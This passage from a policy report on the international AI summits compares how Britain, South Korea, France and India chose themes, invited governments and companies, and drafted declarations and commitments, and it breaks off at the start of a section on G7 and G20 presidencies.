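The May workshop offers some evidence of this demand. Participants wanted the Geneva summit to deal with biometric surveillance, data taken from communities without consent, and the energy and water that data centres use. African participants asked how lower-income countries could get access to data and computing power. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants wanted the summit to cover these subjects as well as long-term risks from frontier AI. Their requests support a broader agenda than Bletchley's, but not less attention to safety.

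The British government argued in 2023 that other forums could handle present harms, and that argument has become more convincing since. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, with participants from more than 170 countries, and Swiss officials have said they don't want the Geneva summit to duplicate it. The more the UN covers development, rights and access, the stronger the case for using a two-day summit for something the UN does less well. Frontier AI could be that subject, but this depends partly on whether the governments and companies that matter most are willing to discuss it in Geneva.

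The critics have good reason to say that safety lost its central place, but having more themes doesn't fully explain why. A host with seven themes can still reserve a morning for leaders to discuss the most dangerous systems. Some safety work has also continued regardless of the host's themes. Governments at Bletchley backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and full editions came out shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. The report could give ministers evidence to consider, though only the host could put it on the leaders' agenda.

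## How hosts decide who is invited

After choosing a summit's subjects, the host decides which governments, companies and other organisations to invite, and which guests may enter each meeting. Hosts say least about access to meetings, but it can matter as much as an invitation, because a guest can spend two days at a summit without being admitted to the leaders' talks.

### The countries at Bletchley Park

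In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government set a limit of around 100 participants. It planned to invite a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area".

Space was part of the reason. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, mentioned both the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees*, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, called the size limit a "downside of Bletchley Park" but said it had made the technology ministry more disciplined about attendance. The government had chosen the venue, so it could have held a bigger summit.

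Ministers also gave other criteria. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), Sunak described the invited countries as the most advanced in using AI. When a member of parliament asked whether the Chinese genomics company BGI had been invited, the technology ministry did not say, but answered that it had considered national security in choosing guests, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

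Nobody could have worked out the guest list from these criteria. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries as taking part:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea
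- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda
- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile, the United States

This list includes Rwanda but not Sweden, and the British government did not explain either choice. Only six of the EU's 27 member states took part, the same six that the news site Sifted had named as invited by early September. The government therefore seems to have settled that part of the list about two months before the summit.

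Even a list this short changed at the last minute. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed guests dated the day before the opening, includes New Zealand but not Chile, while the reverse is true of the list of countries that took part. New Zealand signed the declaration a year later.

More people came to the 2023 AI Safety Summit than the UK government had planned for. About 150 attended over the two days, according to the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The government published the names of organisations but not of the people they sent, which makes it hard to count the ministers. In January 2024 it told an MP that a fuller list was still to come and that it was following data protection procedures, according to StreetGuide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

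### Why Britain invited China

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that China was welcome. A week earlier, news had emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported. Sunak made the same case in the October speech, saying that a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers.

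*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already argued that China would be more likely to adopt international rules if it could see itself as one of their creators. It added that inviting China later might achieve much less, because China was developing its own rules and its policy could soon become harder to influence. But some contributors thought that China's presence might make other guests less keen to come and the discussions less productive.

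Sunak also faced opposition from fellow Conservatives. A week before the summit, former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation, according to City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*. Her letter, quoted in Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), called for Britain to work with its allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that other critics compared the government's position to appeasement. The Labour MP Darren Jones, however, wrote that China ought to be there.

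Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, noted that inviting China seemed to contradict Britain's own warnings about the country, but thought there were good reasons to do it. Britain wanted to lead on AI governance, and China had advanced AI and detailed rules for it. The Chinese government accepted but kept the option to withdraw until the last moment, possibly because the United States had just tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China.

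In the end, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, came to Bletchley, and China signed the declaration. The fear that other guests would lose interest doesn't seem to have come true, since all the invited governments planned to send senior representatives, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023). The worry about less productive discussions is harder to dismiss, because the British government appears to have shared it. It included China in the first day's large meeting but did not list it for the second day's small one.

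### China and the second-day meeting

Sunak chaired the second-day meeting of what the government described as a small group of "like-minded" senior representatives. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked why China had been left out of the final day, Sunak did not answer directly.

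But Wu was there that day, according to a statement by China's science ministry that Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported the day after the summit ended. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, also write that Wu attended the closed meetings of government leaders, and that this was not publicly acknowledged at the time. A British spokesperson would not say which countries had taken part.

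The main document from that day, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), does not mention China. This chair's statement on the session records an agreement by ten countries, the EU and ten companies to work together on testing new AI models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Either Britain did not ask China to join or China refused, and the Chinese ministry declined to explain. Reuters suggested that the vice minister's rank might also have kept Wu out of the public events, since the guests that day included the US vice president and the president of the European Commission.

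Britain's handling of China shows that a host can vary a guest's status without changing the invitation. Sunak could tell critics at home that the sensitive talks were for like-minded countries, while China still had a representative at a meeting with world leaders. But the arrangement also confused the public record, and for a day people outside the summit believed that China had missed a meeting that its government says it attended.

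### Companies, campaigners and the open letter

Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford wrote on X in early October that the summit was about the risks of the most powerful models, so it was right to invite the companies building them. Clifford rejected the charge that this would help the largest companies keep out competitors, saying the aim was to put companies with potentially dangerous systems under more scrutiny and leave others free to innovate.

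Critics quoted by Tech Monitor were not persuaded. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, warned of a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". The investor Ekaterina Almasque thought governments needed to hear from start-ups to write good rules for them.

The largest protest, an open letter to Sunak from more than 100 organisations and individuals, came on 30 October, two days before the summit. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group organised the letter, and Cantwell-Corn (2023) published it for them in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories included Amnesty International and union federations from the United States and Europe.

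The letter called the summit a closed event that had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". Its examples were people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, people whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan, and people under biometric surveillance. The signatories wanted those most exposed to such harms to take part as equals at the summit and in the work that followed.

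The published guest list supports only part of the complaint. It names 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 companies and industry bodies. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, signed the letter and were also on the guest list. But the list includes no trade unions, so the TUC had good reason to object. The letter described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", but did not claim that the government had shut out civil society altogether.

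Clifford's explanation does not fit the list very well either. The guests included the cybersecurity company Darktrace, the chip designer Graphcore and the defence software company Helsing, none of which was building the most powerful models. The government may have had good reasons to invite them, but it had evidently relaxed the rule it gave to disappointed start-ups. Half of the 40 companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

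The government offered everyone else ways to take part outside the summit. It held question-and-answer sessions on social media and partnered with four British institutions on preparatory events in October. It promised that their results would feed directly into the planning. The Royal Society's event was on 25 October. According to Bloomberg, officials hoped to finish the wording of the declaration by that day, so anything said at the event probably came too late to affect it.

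The government also withheld the guest list for most of this period. When journalists from the non-profit group The Citizens asked for it in October, officials replied that hosts do not normally confirm guests so far ahead, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023). The delay left groups that were unhappy with the balance of the list almost no time to argue for changes, though it may be normal for a meeting of heads of government, whose plans can change.

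### How the list changed at Seoul

For Seoul, the two hosts mostly invited the same governments that Britain had invited before. CSIS wrote that they used the same invitation list. Both governments issued the invitations to leaders. Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, for example, took part at the invitation of both Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol, according to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

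The UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments including the two hosts, and all of them had been at Bletchley. The organisations invited changed much more between the two summits.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments on the published guest list, including hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Countries that signed the broadest statement | 28 and the EU | 27 and the EU |
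| Countries named in the text from the smaller session | 10 and the EU | 10 and the EU |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Academic and civil society organisations | 46 | 9 |

Sources give different numbers of countries for the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers' session included representatives of 30 countries, all involved in the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had backed at Bletchley. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) counts 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement, although the participants list names only 20 governments. Some ministers may have joined by video or signed without attending. China took part but did not sign the statement.

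Outsiders could at least check whether a country met the criterion of involvement in the scientific report. But the governments at Bletchley had launched the report, so a country that Britain had not invited in 2023 was less likely to meet the criterion in 2024.

Civil society lost far more places between Bletchley and Seoul than governments or companies did. The Bletchley list had five times as many academic and civil society organisations as the Seoul list. This doesn't prove that the hosts wanted to hear less from campaigners, because Seoul was a smaller event and South Korea's AI Global Forum ran alongside it with mostly the same participants. Still, companies outnumbered academic and civil society organisations two to one in Seoul, which they had not done at Bletchley.

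Hosts also favour organisations from their own country. The Bletchley list included British companies such as Arm, Darktrace, Faculty and Graphcore, none of which was on the Seoul list. In Seoul, four of the 18 companies and industry bodies were Korean: LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom. Two of the nine academic and civil society organisations were Korean universities.

The inner group hardly changed between Bletchley and Seoul, less than seven months later, although no rule had made it permanent. The Seoul Declaration, which came out of the leaders' video session on the first evening, names the same ten countries and the EU as the testing agreement at Bletchley. South Korea's presidential office said the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore, along with representatives of the UN, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Samsung, according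 to Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024).

China again did not take part in the leaders' session. The presidential office said China did not plan to join but would send someone to the ministers' meeting the next day. That wording suggests China chose not to attend, but CSIS reported that the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting.

### Larger guest lists in Paris and New Delhi

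France and India dropped the British limit, and participants from over 100 countries came to each of their summits. Getting in was no longer difficult for most governments, so what mattered was whether a government's leader had a speaking slot, whether its officials helped run a working group, and whether anyone important came to its session.

In New Delhi, the Indian government controlled much of this through its working groups and its choice of sessions. Most participating countries did not co-chair a working group. A campaign group that Britain would have turned away in 2023 could hope to hold a panel in New Delhi, but it competed for attention with many others and with a huge exhibition, and the leaders met separately.

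Some governments attended the larger summits but did not endorse the declaration, so attendance did not mean agreement. A long guest list shows that many governments thought a summit worth attending, and perhaps that they did not want to miss it when others were going.

### What a host cannot control

A host cannot make the leaders it invites attend. Less than two weeks before Bletchley, Bloomberg reported that Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader apart from Sunak who had agreed to come. The United States planned to send Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo instead of President Joe Biden. Germany and Canada chose the ministers responsible for digital policy and industry instead of Chancellor Olaf Scholz and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Israel's prime minister had planned to come, but the war with Hamas made that unlikely.

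These refusals matter to the host because a summit's value to it depends partly on who attends. Anand Menon, who directs the research group UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the summit was about making Sunak look like a world leader, "so it does matter who turns up". The refusals may matter less to the summit's work, since a digital minister who knows the subject can be more useful in a discussion of model testing than a head of government reading from a script. But a junior guest may have to consult their government before agreeing to anything new.

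Invitations usually go from one official to another of similar rank. Ireland's representative at Bletchley told parliament that the invitation had come from Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2023). Seoul's leaders' session was online, so a prime minister needed only a few hours to attend. The ministers' meeting was in person, and Canada and the Netherlands said beforehand that they would not send representatives, according to Fast Company Middle East. The official list includes Canada, whose government took part in the leaders' session, but not the Netherlands.

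Guests from poorer countries face other obstacles. Hall and Ray found that Britain had waited until a month or less before the summit to tell guests from outside government that they could come. The average wait for a British visa was three weeks. A researcher in Nairobi who heard a month ahead would have had about a week to spare, and would still have needed money for the flight. Hall and Ray thought the late notice had helped make the guests more alike. They praised Britain for including governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but found that the guests from outside government came mostly from European and American institutions.

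A host can reduce these problems by sending invitations earlier, paying for travel, speeding up visas or letting people take part online. It has less power over its allies' opinions. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent before inviting China. No rule gave the United States a veto, but a summit on advanced AI without American officials and companies would have had little point.

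### How the guest list affects the results

Invited governments can often comment on a summit's texts before it begins. Bloomberg saw a draft of the Bletchley Declaration about ten days before the summit opened, when governments were already close to agreeing on how to describe AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Governments that were not among the 28 at the summit had no formal part in those talks. They could add their names to the finished text later, as New Zealand did.

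A small group can also agree on more. On the first day at Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, agreed on a general description of AI's risks. On the second day, the smaller group agreed on a specific plan for governments to test new models before and after release, with the companies' cooperation. The network of AI safety institutes agreed on at Seoul also began with a small group. Size was probably not the only reason. A group of ten that included China and Russia might not have agreed on anything, but these governments were mostly allies, and several had advanced AI companies or were setting up institutes of their own.

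The choice of companies also mattered because the testing plan was voluntary and needed the consent of the companies whose models the governments wanted to test. This is the best argument for Clifford's approach, and it justifies inviting OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is a weaker reason to leave others out. The chair's summary mentions civil society representatives at the second day's talks, but the testing statement names only governments and companies. An independent researcher or a union official could have asked who would check the results, and the companies could still have agreed to the plan.

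Participants can raise a subject at a summit even when the people most affected by it are absent. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley discussed bias, election interference and developing countries' lack of access to AI. But the firmest commitments were about testing advanced models, the subject that mattered most to the host and the guests it had chosen for the second day. Martin, who thought the summit a success, warned that most of the world's population lives in countries unlikely to accept the results of what could look like an Anglo-American discussion. Nigeria and Brazil were at Bletchley, but Martin expected them to demand more influence.

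Large summits answer that objection better, but delegates from 100 countries can't draft a text together in one hall. Negotiators work in smaller meetings or exchange drafts beforehand, as they did before New Delhi. Bletchley's guests did much the same, but outsiders can more easily tell who took part when the summit is small. The 2023 testing statement names every government and company behind it, while the New Delhi Declaration doesn't show which of its 92 endorsers shaped the wording and which only agreed to it.

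## How hosts choose and draft the outcome documents

No rule requires an AI summit to end with a text, but every host so far has wanted at least one outcome document. The document gives officials a deadline to work towards and the host a result to show at home.

A host that wants an outcome document has to decide what kind to seek, who writes the first draft, who may comment on it, when to stop accepting changes and when to publish. The kind of document matters most because it determines whose agreement the host will need.

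### Whose agreement each kind of text needs

| Kind of text | Who has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's statement | Only the chair | Bletchley statement on safety testing |
| Declaration | Each government that endorses it | New Delhi Declaration |
| Company commitments | Each company that signs | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul |

The host has to write a declaration that other governments will sign. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask for a change and, if the host refuses, decline to sign. It can't stop the others from signing, because the summit series doesn't require unanimity. But a host may be embarrassed if an important government doesn't sign, so the governments whose signatures it most wants have the most influence over the wording.

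A chair's statement is the host's own account of what participants concluded. Guests don't sign it, so they can't block it. But a host that wrongly attributes a promise to another government can expect a public denial, so it has good reason to check such passages beforehand. A chair's statement also carries less weight than a declaration, because governments can more easily disown a text they didn't sign.

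Company commitments don't need any government's approval, although the host may help write them. One summit can produce all three kinds of text, and a host that can't get a point into one can put it in another.

### Bletchley's declaration and chair's statements

Governments negotiated the Bletchley Declaration in the weeks before the summit, and the British government published it on the first day, so the discussions there can't have had much effect on it. Its language on risk is the strongest in any of the main declarations. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

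The declaration is much weaker on what governments should do. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, but set no deadlines. They wrote twice that approaches could vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording made it easier for countries with very different laws, such as China and the United States, to sign the same text.

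The more specific plans came out the next day in the chair's statement on safety testing. According to the UK government, the governments at that session recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate advanced models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results where it was safe and to work towards common testing methods. The ten companies at the session included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

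The United Kingdom also used the statement to announce its new AI Safety Institute. Other governments didn't have to approve the institute, but participants welcomed it in the statement. In this way, a host can present a national project as part of an international result.

As chair, the UK government also published a summary of the whole summit and texts on particular parts of it. One of these texts summarised the first day's roundtables. In *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the government explained that it was publishing the summaries as chair and not as British policy, though its website filed them under "policy paper". Another text, a chair's statement under the same main title (2023), recorded that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The report began in that statement, which nobody else had signed, but it continued after the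 UK's time as chair ended.

A chair's statement can also gain support later. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of the same ten countries and the EU acknowledged the Bletchley statement on testing. They used it as a starting point for cooperation between their safety institutes, though they didn't formally adopt it.

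### Seoul's texts and their Paris deadline

The Seoul summit produced two main government texts, one from the leaders and one from the ministers. The leaders also issued an annex on safety science, which the Australian government treats as a third outcome document. The leaders' declaration is short and general. Its signatories described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, supported the work of AI safety institutes and promised to help close digital divides.

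The ministers' statement had more than twice as many endorsers but was more specific about danger. It gives examples of severe risks, including models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. The ministers hoped to have proposals before the French summit for thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. So a larger group doesn't always produce a vaguer text, although China didn't sign this one.

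The two hosts also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies initially signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

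One of the 16 was Zhipu AI, a Chinese company. It could sign whether or not the Chinese government endorsed the ministers' statement, so company commitments can reach further than a declaration. The disadvantage is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. The commitments contain no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or weakens its framework later.

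Both the ministers and the companies had made Paris the deadline for their promises, but France hadn't written either promise and had no duty to follow them up. CSIS found that many of the companies published frameworks in time, which each could do whatever France put on the programme. The governments' promise depended more on the host because they needed somewhere to present joint proposals. The French statement contains no risk thresholds and no plan for developing them.

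### How France drafted its statement

EU records show the European side of how the French text was drafted. On 2 December 2024 the EU's member governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate on the EU's behalf. The Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Commission submitted the final version, revised in response to their feedback, on 4 February.

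The member governments voted in writing. The vote ended on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions, with all in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The text was therefore more or less final four days before the summit opened. France could still have changed it to win over another government, but a substantial change would probably have required another round of EU approval.

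Italy voted in favour but added a reservation. The draft announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support public projects in areas such as data, computing power and training, and the Italian government wanted more details before deciding whether to join. France had written that the platform's "founding members" had launched it, so a country could endorse the statement without joining the platform.

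The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the text as it stood on 7 February. It sets out six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- helping innovation and avoiding market concentration
- shaping the future of work
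- making AI sustainable
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

France also proposed practical work on AI's energy use and effects on jobs, mostly through "observatories" that would collect evidence. The draft commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments that began there. But it specifically promised to keep addressing only risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation. It contained nothing about catastrophic harm, loss of control or governments testing new models.

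The weekly AI newsletter Transformer obtained a version dated 30 January and published it before the summit. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in that version on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity. Nick Moës, who ran the AI governance organisation The Future Society, was more positive about parts of it and called the energy observatory an "important step forward".

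The leak had almost no visible effect on the text. Apart from small edits, the version of 7 February has a different sentence about existing governance efforts and a footnote, missing from the leaked copy, that limits the statement to civilian uses of AI. European governments may have won larger changes earlier in January.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The newsletter Transformer had also predicted that American officials were unlikely to sign a statement so focused on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Donald Trump had returned to office on 20 January, after the drafting had begun, and his administration opposed much of what the French text promoted. Bradley thought that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should consider doing the same.

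Both governments declined. The American government didn't publish a list of objections, but Vice President JD Vance made its general position clear in a speech at the summit. He had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. He also criticised European rules on technology companies. His remarks don't show which sentences, if any, the United States wanted France to remove.

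A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Having several texts to choose from allowed it to reject the main one without rejecting the whole summit.

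France would have struggled to satisfy both governments. The United States seemed to want less international governance, while Britain wanted a clearer account of it and more on security. Stronger language on dangerous AI might have answered Britain's objection, but it would have appealed even less to the US administration, which disliked talk of safety.

Other governments signed more readily. ThePrint counted 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories, including China, Australia and the Vatican, so some may have signed late. India signed as co-chair.

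The published text makes this support look broader than it was. The draft began with participants from "XX countries", and France replaced "XX" with "over 100", as in the copy in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Over 100 countries took part, but only about 60 governments supported the priorities that "we" affirm in the following paragraphs.

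France and India released another Paris text without asking for signatures. The summit's working group on governance brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups over seven months. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* gives the French and Indian co-chairs' own account of the areas the group mapped. If the hosts had presented it as a declaration, the 29 states would have had to negotiate the wording.

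France could also have issued the main statement as a chair's statement once it knew that the United States would refuse to sign. That would have hidden the division, but France would have lost the endorsements of China, India and most of Europe. It kept its text and accepted fewer signatories. France had nearly complete control over the drafting, but neither the United States, which had the most advanced AI companies, nor the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, endorsed the result.

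### Why the New Delhi Declaration came late

India's drafting followed a similar timetable. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) lists the summit on EU governments' agenda for 22 January 2026, and a later Council notice (2026) lists it for 5 February. The governments received the revised draft on 10 February. By 13 February they had the version that the EU would endorse, which appears in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). As with Paris, this was six days before the key meeting.

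The leaders met on Thursday 19 February, but India didn't publish the declaration that day. On Friday the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). He wouldn't discuss the declaration's contents, and outsiders knew little about them beyond one sentence on sharing AI's benefits, which TIME found in an EU press release.

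The text finally appeared late on Saturday 21 February with 88 endorsers, including the United States and China (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Some accounts put its release later. Nachiappan's *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, a National University of Singapore briefing dated Monday 23 February, still described the declaration as unfinished. The mistake is understandable because India released its main result on a weekend, after most guests had gone home.

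The wording doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Apart from one deletion, the published declaration differs from the 13 February text only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. India had left a blank for the number of participating countries and removed it rather than filling it in, which was convenient because the list kept growing. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), a copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* reports 91, and the foreign ministry's list has 92. The ministry's list includes Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which are not on the embassy's.

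The final 92 endorsers are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the text. So did Iran, Israel and the United States, a week before American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. A text acceptable to all of these governments was unlikely to commit any of them to much.

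### What India left out

India may have softened the declaration to win these endorsements, but any substantive softening happened before 10 February, and no public record shows who asked for which changes. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the declaration with the text that the United States and Britain had refused a year earlier.

The New Delhi Declaration omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two words in the Paris title most likely to annoy the Trump administration. It also omits "governance", "human rights" and "gender". France had listed UN resolutions, UNESCO and several other bodies, while India referred only to "existing international and other initiatives". India's text also includes a promise to respect national sovereignty and national laws.

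India used the word "voluntary" ten times in the declaration, in every section except the preamble. Governments "take note of" most of the initiatives in the text, which in diplomatic language means that they acknowledge them without approving them. These include a charter on wider access to AI and a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy. A government could endorse the declaration without agreeing to take part in either.

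These choices fit American policy. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said on the Friday of the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal international structures.

But the choices also fitted Indian policy. In December, Krishnan had told CSIS that India didn't want to rush into tight regulation and that it strongly emphasized voluntary compliance by companies. India might have written much the same text even if the United States had shown no interest in it.

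During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and signed a bilateral statement on AI with the United States, as Nachiappan describes. The United States therefore had reasons to help the summit succeed that were unrelated to the declaration's wording, though this doesn't prove that the American endorsement was part of a bargain.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain from the text. In Paris it had asked for more clarity on governance and more about national security. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention governance and discusses security only briefly and in general terms. Either Britain no longer cared as much about these points, or they hadn't been the whole reason for its refusal. Signing was easier once the United States had decided to sign too.

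India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by companies. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies would share aggregated, anonymous findings about how people use AI, to help governments prepare for changes in work, and would improve how they test models in different languages and settings. Both could be useful, especially in countries where models perform poorly in local languages. But the commitments contain no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and TIME noted that they did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

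Dawn reported that experts also criticized the declaration for offering voluntary initiatives instead of concrete pledges. In BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome didn't include them. India could have described those conversations in a chair's summary, which wouldn't have needed 92 endorsements.

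### The host's theme and the need for signatures

| | Bletchley | Seoul (leaders) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks from advanced AI | Possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Particular responsibility of frontier developers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Safety tests by developers; more public expertise | Support for safety institutes and shared research | No plan to test models | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks |
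| Access and development | Help for developing countries to build capacity | Closing digital divides | First of six priorities | Main subject |
| Next meeting | "Again in 2024" | Summit in France | Other AI events | Not mentioned |

The omission of severe risks from the Paris text looks mostly like the host's decision. As an explanation, Transformer points to Anne Bouverot, the summit's chief organiser, who had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". France, India and China had all signed the Bletchley text in 2023, so they had been able to accept its language on catastrophic harm. France did not drop that language to keep the United States on board, since it kept plenty of other wording that the Americans were likely to dislike.

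In New Delhi the two influences are hard to separate. India wanted less emphasis on safety, and the United States wanted nothing that resembled global governance. A short text about access and voluntary projects suited both. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. The working group had been called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Britain had by then replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, so the new heading may have pleased some signatories as well as the host.

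The growing attention to access and development follows the hosts' themes more clearly. France and India both wanted to attract countries that had felt left out of the earlier summits, and India built its whole programme around their concerns. But the British also included a passage on helping developing countries, even though their summit was mainly about frontier AI. They hoped Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, among others, would sign, so they probably included the passage more because of the guests than because of the theme.

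Hosts' need for signatures is clearest in the documents' qualifications. At Bletchley governments could act according to "national circumstances", and in New Delhi nearly everything was voluntary. Hosts lose little by including such phrases, because the document still covers the subjects they chose but requires less of each signatory.

Neither explanation fully accounts for why the Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention the next summit. France had an obvious reason to mention India's summit, since India was its co-chair. Leaving the next summit out spared signatories from committing to the series, but there is no evidence that any of them asked for this.

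## What G7 and G20 presidencies can and cannot do

The G7 and the G20 are the standing forums most like the AI summits. Neither has a treaty or a permanent secretariat, and a different government takes the chair each year. That government picks the venue, sets the priorities and drafts the texts, much as an AI summit host does. But it takes over a group that already has members, working practices and unfinished work.

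| | AI summit host | G7 or G20 presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Chooses it | Can only add a slogan |
| Themes | Chooses them and sets up any working groups | Chooses priorities but inherits working groups |
| Guests | Invites whom it likes | Can add guests, but by custom invites every member |
| Documents | Needs only the governments that sign | Needs every member for a joint text |

### Members, rotation and consensus

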